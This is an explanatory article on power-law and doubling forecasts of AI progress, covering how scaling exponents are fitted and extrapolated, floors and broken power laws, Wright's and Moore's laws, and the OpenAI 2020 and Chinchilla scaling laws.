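# Power-law forecasts of AI progress and where they break down

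## What a doubling forecast says

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that each time developers double some input, some output changes by a fixed factor. The input may be data, research effort, money or compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a model. The output may be a model's prediction error, its success at tasks, the efficiency of its software or the economic value of its work. This relation is called a power law because the output varies as a power of the input.

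Doubling the area of a square field, for example, makes the fence around it 41% longer, whatever the field's size. One hectare needs 400 metres of fence and two hectares need 566. A hundred hectares need 4,000 metres and two hundred need 5,657.

The best-known power laws in AI come from a 2020 OpenAI paper that plotted the error of language models against compute, data and model size. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) recounts that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, credit these "scaling laws" with leading them to build ever larger systems, but it also calls the returns to compute in those plots extremely poor. These judgements are compatible because progress can be fast despite poor returns if compute grows fast enough.

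### The formula

In symbols, the forecast is

Y = a × X^b

where X is the input, Y is the output, a is a constant that depends on the units, and b is the exponent, which economists call an elasticity. Now put 2X in place of X:

a × (2X)^b = 2^b × (a × X^b)

Doubling the input X multiplies the output by 2^b, whatever the starting value of X. For the fence, b is 0.5, so the factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.41. More generally, multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k^b. Doubling the output takes 2^(1/b) times the input.

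| Exponent b | Output after one doubling of the input | Input needed to double the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 1.78 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 2 |
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 4 |
| 0.1 | × 1.07 | × 1,024 |
| −0.05 | × 0.966 | × 1,048,576 (to halve it) |

With an exponent above 1, returns increase, so doubling the output takes less than twice the input. Between 0 and 1, returns diminish, and the input needed to double the output rises steeply as the exponent shrinks. It is 4 times the original input at an exponent of 0.5 and about a thousand times at 0.1.

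Negative exponents suit outputs for which lower is better. The main one in AI is training loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text. (Researchers also quote its exponential, perplexity.) Forethought reads an exponent of about −0.05 off OpenAI's 2020 plot of loss against compute, where cutting the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million times the compute. Forethought also estimates that each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 70 times the compute of the one before. At −0.05, a factor of 70 lowers the loss by only 19%, yet people who used these models noticed a clear jump each time.

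Part of the explanation may be that exponents multiply along a chain. If Y varies as X^b and Z varies as Y^c, then Z varies as X^(b×c). Suppose, for illustration, that a model's earnings rose as the 20th power of its accuracy, defined here as one divided by the loss. The exponent from compute to accuracy is 0.05, so the exponent from compute to earnings would be 0.05 × 20 = 1, and each doubling of compute would double earnings. Forethought raises this possibility without putting a number on it. An exponent is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which output it describes.

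The constant a cancels out of every ratio, so *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) calls the relation between compute and loss a "ratio law". The law links relative changes in compute to changes in loss, but it doesn't guarantee a particular ability at a given budget. To predict an actual level, a forecaster also needs an anchor, which is one measured output at a known input.

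### Relations that resemble a power law

Several other relations also produce straight lines on charts, and people often describe them in terms of doublings too. Under a logarithmic relation, each doubling of the input adds a fixed amount to the output rather than multiplying it. Under an exponential relation, each added unit of input multiplies the output by a fixed factor. If the output is growing, each successive doubling of the input therefore multiplies it by a larger factor.

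Each of them is a straight line on suitable axes. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10 and 100 are evenly spaced.

| Relation | Formula | Effect of doubling the input | Input axis | Output axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Y = a × X^b | multiplies Y by 2^b | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Logarithmic | Y = a + c × log₂X | adds c to Y | logarithmic | ordinary |
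| Exponential | Y = a × k^X | multiplies Y by k^X | ordinary | logarithmic |

The slope of the line on the power law's chart is b. A reader who skips the axis labels can badly misjudge what a line means. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) gives the example of a chart that OpenAI published with its o1 model. The points rise steadily as compute grows, but only the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in score on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students required multiplying the compute by a fixed factor. The line also can't continue forever, since no score can exceed 100%.

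A power law with a small exponent is hard to distinguish from a logarithmic relation over a short range. If the exponent b is 0.1 and the two relations match at the first doubling, then after ten doublings the power law has multiplied the output by 2 and the logarithmic relation by 1.72. After twenty, the figures are 4 and 2.44. Either relation could easily fit five doublings of noisy data, but their long-run forecasts would be quite different.

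A trend in calendar time is different because it tracks progress against the date instead of an input. The best-known example in AI is the trend in time horizon, which the evaluation group METR defines as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times human experts on most of its tasks, which are mainly software work, and estimates the rest. It then fits a curve to each model's success rate against task length and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon therefore measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model spends working. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, an exponential trend fitted the horizons much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026),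 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

That figure is useful, but it doesn't include any input, such as spending. A doubling forecast has to predict what would happen to the horizon if developers halved their spending next year, and the trend alone gives no way to do that.

The choice of output can also change the shape of the trend. A capability index is a single score for a model, inferred statistically from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). The research group Epoch AI builds one from 41 benchmarks and estimates their relative difficulty from models that have taken several of them. The best score on this index rose linearly after September 2024, by 14 points a year. When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate,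 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, so linear growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, which is measured in hours.

The conversion also works for compute. Suppose the index rose logarithmically with compute, gaining 2.5 points per doubling. Since 5 points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the horizon would double with every two doublings of compute, which is a power law with exponent 0.5. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that the two graphs are essentially the same graph with a transformed vertical axis, and that neither measures capability itself.

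The index cannot show that one model is "twice as capable" as another, because its zero is arbitrary. GPT-5 is now set at 150 by convention, but Lewis notes that it first scored 2.7. A time horizon has a real zero, so doubling it is meaningful, but Lewis objects to treating it as an amount of capability. METR measured 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If minutes were units of capability, that one version change would exceed all earlier progress in AI combined. This is a good objection to reading the horizon as general capability, but it does not apply to forecasts of the horizon itself.

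### From a growing input to a growing output

Power laws turn into forecasts over time once the input has a growth rate. If the input grows exponentially at rate g, then X(t) = X₀ × e^(gt), and substitution gives

Y(t) = a × X₀^b × e^(b × g × t)

The output also grows exponentially, at rate b × g. If the input doubles n times a year, the output doubles b × n times a year. The rule does not work for annual percentages. An input that quadruples each year grows by 300%, but with b = 0.5 the output doubles, so it grows by 100%, not 150%.

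The number of doublings per year in a historical change is the base-2 logarithm of the total multiple, divided by the number of years. Lu applies this to the price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which fell 280-fold in about two years, and gets 4.1 doublings of cost efficiency a year.

If the input keeps growing exponentially, diminishing returns slow exponential progress but do not end it. Forethought cites estimates that training compute was growing about 4-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 a year. Together, these made effective compute, which adjusts for better algorithms so that models of different dates can be compared, grow about 12-fold a year, or 3.6 doublings. At that rate, with an exponent of −0.05, the loss would halve every 5.6 years, ignoring any floor under the loss. Each halving would need a million times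 the effective compute.

Without exponential growth in the input, the output no longer doubles at regular intervals. If b = 0.5 and the input starts at one unit in year 1 and rises by one unit a year, the output doubles by year 4, again by year 16 and again by year 64.

In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), Douglas and Verstyuk apply the growth rule to several decades of history. Computing resources doubled about every two years, while the yearly number of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten. An exponent of 0.2 accounts for the difference, because 0.2 times half a doubling a year is a tenth of a doubling a year. They took 0.2 from US industry statistics, as the share of value added that research organisations do not spend on payroll, rather than fitting it to the output data.

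The formula is Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is computing capital, L is the number of researchers and A is productivity. If the number of researchers had doubled every 20 years, that would have added 0.04 doublings a year and cut the output's doubling time from ten years to about seven. The five-to-one ratio comes from the computing term alone, so growth in staff or productivity would change it.

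Benchmark measures in the same paper doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers and patents. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this happened because AI was taking a growing share of all computing. They cite work in which the compute used for milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. Two doublings a year times 0.2 gives 0.4 doublings a year, or one every 2.5 years. Their explanation therefore fits the benchmark results, although they offered it after the fact.

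### What a complete statement must fix

A sentence such as "doubling compute improves models by 40%" leaves most of the forecast open. A complete version settles six matters.

- The input and its unit. Compute, electricity and money are different inputs, because chips and software become more efficient. Lu separates the work a model requires from the energy and time it takes to supply that work, and an exponent for one will not carry over to the other.
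- The output, its unit and the test. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. They still failed more than half the time, while Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. "A time horizon of so many hours" means little without the task set.
- What stays constant. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the main result of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026): the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and faster growth in compute was not the reason. METR's rough estimate was that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found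 most informative, so outsiders cannot check this. If METR is right, a rule with compute as its only input, fitted to the earlier period, would have predicted too little.
- The range. One exponent holds over some range of the input, called a regime, and floors or breaks in the curve can end it. Measurements have a range too: in May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on the task suite it was then using.
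- The time lag. Developers buy compute months before the resulting model is released. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month error in the lag changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 3.2.
- The uncertainty. Small exponents are very sensitive here. At −0.05, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute, and at −0.06 about a hundred thousand times.

### Testing a function

A doubling forecast is a function that gives an output for every input in its range, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one number for one date. *Scorable Functions*, an essay from the forecasting group QURI, proposes that forecasters submit such functions as code. One example function takes the interest rate and the unemployment rate and returns a probability distribution for US inflation. Once the real figures are known, the platform runs the function on them and scores the result.

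Forecasting output per doubling of compute, rather than by date, separates errors about how fast compute will grow from errors about how output depends on compute. Suppose one forecaster expects compute to double twice in a year, with an exponent of 0.5, and another expects it to double four times, with an exponent of 0.25. Both predict that output will double within the year. If it does, the date alone doesn't show which forecaster had the right exponent. If records show that compute doubled twice, the first forecaster's exponent was right, since the second's would have raised output to only 1.41 times its starting level.

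The test also covers the forecast only up to that input. If compute doubled twice, the test doesn't show what ten doublings would have done, because two functions that agree at two doublings may differ enormously at ten.

Take the claim "AI gets much better whenever companies scale up". A testable version, with invented numbers, might read:

> Each doubling of training compute between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP multiplies a model's 50% time horizon on METR's Time Horizon 1.1 tasks by 1.4 (80% interval: 1.2 to 1.7). This applies to models from one developer with the same training method, data mix and computing budget per task. METR measures each model within three months of its release.

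Suppose the developer's present model, inside that range, has a horizon of 2 hours. If the next model uses 8 times the compute, which is three doublings, the function gives 2 × 1.4³ = 5.5 hours, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 9.8. If it uses only 4 times the compute, the same function gives 3.9 hours, so the forecast doesn't need revising. A result of 12 hours at 8 times the compute would count against the forecast but not refute it, since one result in five should fall outside an 80% interval. If the developer switches to a better training method, the condition fails and the result doesn't test the forecast. A forecaster who expects such a switch should use effective compute as the input and say in advance how to measure it.

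## Estimating the exponent and testing it beyond the data

To replace the invented factor of 1.4 in that forecast with a real one, a forecaster has to estimate it from past results, usually in five steps:

1. Collect pairs of input and output, such as the compute and final loss of several models. As Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) explain in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, the models typically have to share an architecture and a source of training data, and differ only in their size and the amount of data.
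2. Take the logarithm of both numbers in each pair. The power law Y = a × X^b then becomes log Y = log a + b × log X, which is a straight line.
3. Fit the line by choosing the values of log a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and the points.
4. Read off the slope, which is the exponent b.
5. Predict the output at a larger input that played no part in the fit, then measure it and compare.

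Suppose a developer trains four models and counts compute in multiples of the smallest run.

| Compute C | Loss L | log₁₀ C | log₁₀ L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0 | 0.301 |
| 10 | 1.746 | 1 | 0.242 |
| 100 | 1.557 | 2 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | 1.416 | 3 | 0.151 |

The best line has a slope of −0.050 and a = 1.98, so each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3.4%. The line misses each point by only about 1%, and its R² (the share of the variation in log loss that the line accounts for) is 0.994. The developer then trains a fifth model with a compute of 10,000. The line predicts a loss of 1.25, but the model's loss is 1.31. This miss is almost five times as large as the largest one in the fit.

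The four points did contain a warning that they might lie on a curve, because the line runs below the first and last points and above the middle two. But real measurements are noisy, and noise of 1% or 2% would hide a pattern this small.

### Two curves through the same points

The losses in the table come from L = 1 + C^(−0.127), a power law with a floor of 1. Between C = 1 and C = 1,000, this curve stays within about 2% of L = 2C^(−0.05), which has no floor, but the two curves diverge beyond that range.

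| Compute C | L = 2C^(−0.05) | L = 1 + C^(−0.127) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 1.75 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 million | 1.00 | 1.17 |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 1.07 |

For a forecaster who wants to know when a model will reach some level, the gap in compute matters more than the gap in loss. The plain power law reaches a loss of 1.17 at a compute of about 43,000, and the curve with the floor reaches it at a million, 23 times as much. The curve with the floor never reaches a loss of 1.00, which the plain power law reaches at a compute of about a million.

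R² cannot show which curve is right, because a straight line accounts for most of the variation in almost any steady decline. A better check is to fit each half of the data separately. In the example, the slope is −0.057 for the lower half of the range and −0.043 for the upper half, so the exponent is shrinking. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) applies this check to real training runs and finds a shallower slope in the later half in every case, even though each half covered only about a factor of two in training exposure. It concludes that a high R² over the whole range does not establish a constant exponent.

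The best-known laws in the field also diverge at large amounts of compute. A post on the forum LessWrong, *a quick note on ai scaling asymptotes* (2022), plots OpenAI's 2020 law, roughly L = 26.4 × C^(−0.05), against the law in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper, which has a floor of 1.69 and larger exponents. The curves are similar over a certain range, but OpenAI's drops below DeepMind's floor at about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. The comparison is rough because the two laboratories used different training data, but the two laws can't both hold far beyond that point.

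### The rival forms

Forecasters mostly choose among four curve shapes. In the formulas below, E is a floor, S is a score where higher is better, and the other letters are constants the forecaster estimates.

| Form | Formula | Behaviour at large C |
|---|---|---|
| Plain power law | L = A × C^(−b) | falls towards zero |
| Power law with a floor | L = E + A × C^(−b) | flattens out at E |
| S-curve with a ceiling | S = S₀ + (S₁ − S₀) / (1 + (C/C₀)^(−k)) | flattens out at S₁ |
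| Smoothly broken power law, one break | L = E + A × C^(−b) × (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c×f) | exponent changes near d, then L flattens out at E |

The S-curve starts at S₀, the score of a model that guesses, and is halfway to its ceiling, S₁, at C₀. It suits test scores, which have a maximum, and researchers also fit it to reinforcement learning. When C is far below C₀, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the score above guessing is close to (S₁ − S₀) × (C/C₀)^k, a plain power law. For a test scored from 0 to 100% with k = 0.5, the S-curve gives 0.99% at a ten-thousandth of C₀ and the power law gives 1%. At a hundredth of C₀, they give 9.1% and 10%. At C₀, they give 50% and 100%. Early results are therefore of very little use for estimating the ceiling.

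Loss also has an upper limit, because a model that has learned nothing still has a finite loss. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, set this limit at the natural logarithm of the number of possible next tokens (the word fragments that a model predicts), or 10.37 for a vocabulary of 32,000. With compute as the only input, their formula is the S-curve upside down. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same three stages for error as training data grows. Error starts on a plateau at the level of a best guess, then declines as a power law, and finally levels off at a floor, so a single exponent describes only the middle stage.

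The upper limit matters most when data are scarce. Bryant and Liu fitted several formulas to nine sets of training runs, holding back roughly the top tenth of runs by either compute or data. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 tests, and the best rival formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large. The Chinchilla formula, which has a floor but no upper limit, missed the runs with the most compute by about 2% on the original Chinchilla data, but by nearly 40% on small image-recognition models that often reused a few examples many times.

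### Broken power laws

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) took the idea for the smoothly broken power law from astrophysics. The loss above the floor falls with exponent b when C is far below d, where the last bracket in the formula is close to 1, and with exponent b + c when C is far above d, where the bracket is close to (C/d)^(−c). With b = 0.05 and c = 0.10, each doubling of C removes 3.4% of the loss above the floor before the break and 9.9% after it. Smaller values of the constant f make the change more abrupt. Each additional break adds another bracket with three more constants. Unlike the other three forms, this curve can rise for a while if c is negative enough, as error sometimes does when models grow.

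With enough breaks, the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is meaningless as evidence. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge this and judged the formula on held-out points at larger inputs. It gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks, compared with 14% for the next best form, and on 75% of 20 language tasks, compared with 10%. To choose the number of breaks, they suggest setting aside the largest few points available for fitting and keeping the number that predicts those points best.

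The results for language modelling itself are less one-sided. In five series of models measured by their loss on new text, adding a floor to the plain power law cut the extrapolation error by a factor of 10 to 22. Allowing a break as well usually improved the forecast a little more, but made it worse in one series. Most of the benefit for loss therefore came from the floor, whereas scores on particular tasks more often needed a break.

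A break beyond the data is much harder to predict. Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers and found that performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only when their data included runs with at least 720 examples. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, and still needed data from at least 415 examples. Data from before a sharp break contain almost no trace of it, and more measurements at the same scale would not help.

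Fitted curves are also less accurate when applied to new families of models. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) fitted S-curves and broken power laws that predict accuracy on 66 tasks from a model's loss. Errors were about four times as large for models from new families as for repeat runs of familiar models, even though the researchers supplied the true loss at every step. A forecast that starts from compute would have to predict the loss too.

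### How the floor changes the exponent

A floor makes the exponent harder to estimate because forecasters can't observe the floor directly and have to infer it from how the curve bends. A higher floor leaves less loss above it, and that remainder has to shrink proportionally faster to match the same data, which requires a larger exponent. In the two-curve example, the exponent is 0.05 with a floor of 0 and 0.127 with a floor of 1.

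*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds the same effect in real models. It fits loss against model size for six models from the public Pythia series, all trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error of the fit by almost a factor of ten. The correct fit on log axes is therefore a curve, although papers commonly draw a straight line. Subtracting the floor first would straighten the curve, but this requires an extremely accurate value for the floor, which usually comes only from fitting the whole curve.

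*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) fixed the floor in advance at 1.55. Using 1.85 instead rescaled the main exponent to about 0.3 and barely changed the other coefficients, so a reader couldn't tell from those other coefficients alone which floor the paper had used.

One remedy is to remove the floor from the calculation. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, take pairs of models in which one had at least as much of both inputs as the other and reached a lower loss. Both losses contain the same floor, so subtracting one from the other cancels it:

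L₁ − L₂ = (E + A × C₁^(−b)) − (E + A × C₂^(−b)) = A × (C₁^(−b) − C₂^(−b))

This is the version for a single input. They fit the exponents to the differences first, then estimate the floor as the median of what is left over. This reduced most of the Chinchilla formula's extrapolation errors on two datasets, which suggests that a poorly estimated floor had caused much of the error. Some of the improvement may instead come from the extra weight the method gives to the most extreme runs.

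Another option is to fit several curves with a shared floor. Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, compared training algorithms on the same text and fitted one floor for all of them. This is reasonable if the floor reflects the unpredictability of the text, which does not depend on the algorithm.

In some physics problems, the floor is known. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, trained networks to approximate the lowest-energy state of a grid of quantum spins. Their error measure is exactly zero for the true state, so the power law needs no extra constant. The exponent ranged from 0.40 for the hardest system to 1.29 for the easiest. Above roughly 40 layers, the networks became harder to train and the power law no longer applied.

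### How many curves fit equally well

Even when the plain power law is correct, noise leaves the exponent uncertain, especially when the inputs span a narrow range. Suppose a developer trains ten models, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of compute, with 2% random error in each loss and a true exponent of −0.05. If compute spans a factor of 1,000, the 95% interval for the size of the exponent runs from about 0.044 to 0.056, and halving the loss would take between 240,000 and 7 million times the compute. If compute spans only a factor of 10, the interval runs from 0.033 to 0.067, and halving the loss would take between 31,000 and 1.3 billion times the compute.

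Adding a floor makes the calculation harder and less certain. Unless the floor is known, the points no longer lie on a straight line, so there is no simple formula for the best fit. Researchers start a computer search from a grid of initial guesses, improve each guess step by step, and keep the best result. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that the search may stop short of the best fit, and that very different curves may fit almost equally well.

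The researchers demonstrated the ambiguity on artificial data with two curves whose fitting errors were both within 1% of the minimum. When they extended the curves to 300 times the largest input in the data, the two estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

Then they took four published series of language models and looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one from the standard search. The compute needed for a target loss differed among those curves by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from poor searching, since the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. The true spread among equally good curves could be wider, because they did not search every possibility.

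Mlodozeniec and Frei also offer a method that searches every possible set of constants. It rewrites the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses, then divides the space of constants into boxes. The lowest and highest corners of each box bound all the predictions inside it, which gives a lower bound on the error of every curve in the box. If that bound is higher than the error of the best curve found so far, the method discards the box. Otherwise, it splits the box and repeats. This produces a band containing every near-best curve. For a formula with three constants, computing each edge of the band at a given scale took under a minute. For the five constants of the Chinchilla formula, the narrow tolerances that matter required too much computation.

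A published exponent is hard to evaluate without an uncertainty interval, and readers often can't reconstruct one. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which stated a law with numbers. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, 19 shared analysis code, and 17 provided the underlying scores or models. Stated intervals can also mislead. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* found the intervals in the original Chinchilla paper implausibly narrow.

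### The record from technology costs

The modern literature on AI scaling laws is too young to show how they perform over decades. The costs of other technologies provide a much longer record. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aircraft of a given design fell as a power law of the number built so far:

cost = a × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative production. If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20%, b is 0.32. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied only the cheaper manufacture of a fixed design, not improvement through new designs. Later researchers applied Wright's law much more widely. Its main rival is a generalised version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year, whatever the level of production.

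In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on the cost and production of 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to the data available by a past date, forecasting later costs and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The square root of the error in log cost rose linearly with the forecasting horizon, at a typical rate of 2.5% a year, so the error itself grew faster at longer horizons.

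Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned Moore's law into a forecast with a range of outcomes and applied it to 53 technologies. They treat log cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant average plus a random shock. The simplest version shows why errors grow. Let K be the typical size of a shock, and suppose the forecaster estimates the average from the last m yearly changes. Looking ahead τ years, two errors add up:

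- The τ future shocks contribute a variance of K² × τ.
- The estimated average is off by an amount with variance K²/m. The forecaster repeats that mistake every year, so it contributes K² × τ²/m.

The total variance of the forecast error after τ years is K² × (τ + τ²/m). With five yearly changes (m = 5) and shocks of 10% (K = 0.1), the typical error is 11% after one year, a factor of about 1.4 after five years and a factor of 2.7 after twenty. Future shocks and the mistake in the estimated trend contribute equally at five years, and beyond that the mistake in the trend contributes more. Farmer and Lafond also let part of one year's shock carry over into the next, which widens the range if the carry-over is positive.

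I think this lesson applies fairly directly to AI, though the numbers will differ. A trend fitted to a few years of data can be useful for forecasting the next year or two but nearly useless for the next twenty.

Lafond and colleagues (2018), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, made the same kind of forecast with Wright's law and compared the errors of the two laws. In the vast majority of cases, the errors had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did only slightly better overall. Its advantage looked largest at the longest horizons, but the researchers put little weight on this because there were few forecasts that far ahead. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, and errors in that forecast could easily cancel a small advantage.

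### Confusing time with input

Nagy and colleagues credit the explanation for this near-tie to Devendra Sahal, who had pointed out that the two laws become indistinguishable when production grows exponentially. By the growth rule for power laws, if production grows at a steady rate g, cost falls under Wright's law at the steady rate b × g, which is Moore's law. Conversely, if cost falls at a steady rate m while production grows at a steady rate g, a plot of cost against production on log axes is a straight line with slope −m/g, even if production has no effect on cost.

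Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. Suppose production has doubled every two years, and cost has fallen 20% with each doubling. Growth then slows to one doubling in ten years. Over that decade, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall 20%, while Moore's law predicts that it will keep falling 20% every two years, for a total of 67%. Data on cost and production from before the slowdown could not have shown which law was right.

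A power-law forecast can depend heavily on how fast its input is assumed to grow, as forecasts of launch costs show. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) fits Wright's law to the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit and projects that it will fall from about $3,800 now to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 by 2040. These dates assume that payload to orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average between 2010 and 2025. The study also runs a slower scenario based on average growth over the past 30 years and a faster one based on the past 10. The exponent is also uncertain, since a statistical test found that the curve became steeper around 2010.

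The same confusion arises in AI forecasts because compute has grown roughly exponentially. Suppose that training compute quadruples each year and the time horizon doubles each year. One forecaster concludes that the horizon grows by a factor of 1.41 with each doubling of compute, and another that it doubles every year regardless of compute. Both conclusions fit the past perfectly. If compute then only doubles each year, the first forecaster expects the horizon to be 2.8 times as long after three years, and the second expects it to be 8 times as long.

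Developers can separate the effects of compute and time without waiting for a slowdown. They can train models at the same date and with the same methods but different amounts of compute, as in the five-step procedure above, so that any difference between the models comes from compute. This measures only the effect of compute under present methods and leaves out any gains from better algorithms over the years.

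Outsiders usually have to compare released models, and different developers get different results from the same compute, so each developer has its own constant a in the formula. *Detectability limits of scaling laws* (2026) shows that the data can't determine the exponent b if each developer contributes only one model, because adjusting each developer's constant can cancel any change in b. The exponent becomes measurable with several models of different sizes from the same developer, because one constant can't cancel the change at every size.

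## Training loss against compute, model size and data

Most forecasts of training loss rest on OpenAI's 2020 law or DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla law, which recommend very different models for the same compute.

### OpenAI's law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training tokens and compute, and found that loss followed a simple power law in each.

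| Input | Fitted law | Range tested | Change in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters N | L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 768 to 1.5 billion | −5.1% |
| Tokens D | L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 22 million to 23 billion | −6.4% |
| Compute C, in FLOP | L = (2.7 × 10^28 / C)^0.050 | a factor of about 10^8 | −3.4% |

Each law holds only while the other inputs are plentiful. The large constants in the laws depend on how the developer splits text into tokens, so they have no fundamental meaning. The model's proportions had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40.

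Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and data. The best model size grew with compute as C^0.73, and the amount of data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as much text. Several laboratories built models that favored size over data in this way. GPT-3, for instance, had 175 billion parameters but trained on only 300 billion tokens.

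Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that this advice led to a contradiction. If data (D) grows with compute (C) as C^0.27, and loss can fall no faster than D^(−0.095), loss can fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). But the compute law has it falling as C^(−0.05). The two lines cross at about 9 × 10^23 FLOP and a loss of 1.7, beyond which the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data allows. They put the uncertainty at a factor of ten either way and concluded that their laws must fail at or before the crossing. GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Forethought's figures, well past the crossing.

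### Chinchilla

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and looked for the size with the lowest loss. The best model size grew as C^0.49 and the best amount of data as C^0.51, so both should roughly double whenever compute quadruples. They also fitted a single formula with two inputs:

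L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E = 1.69 is the lower limit on the loss. The next term, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.339, is the loss added by using too small a model. The last term, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.285, is the loss added by using too little data.

To test the law, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much data. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher.

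| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.053 | 0.221 | 0.274 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.227 |

Lack of data accounted for four fifths of Gopher's avoidable loss. Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test and was cheaper to run. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb.

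### Why the laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best if the decline ends when training does. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they could have been. Most of Kaplan and colleagues' models were also very small, and because the relation between compute and the best loss bends slightly, small models give a misleading slope.

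Later work supports only part of this explanation. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's result on two datasets, then brought it into close agreement with Chinchilla by making three corrections, none of which concerned the final decline of the learning rate. They counted the compute used by the model's last layer, changed the length of the warmup (the opening phase, when the learning rate rises), and tuned the optimiser separately for each scale.

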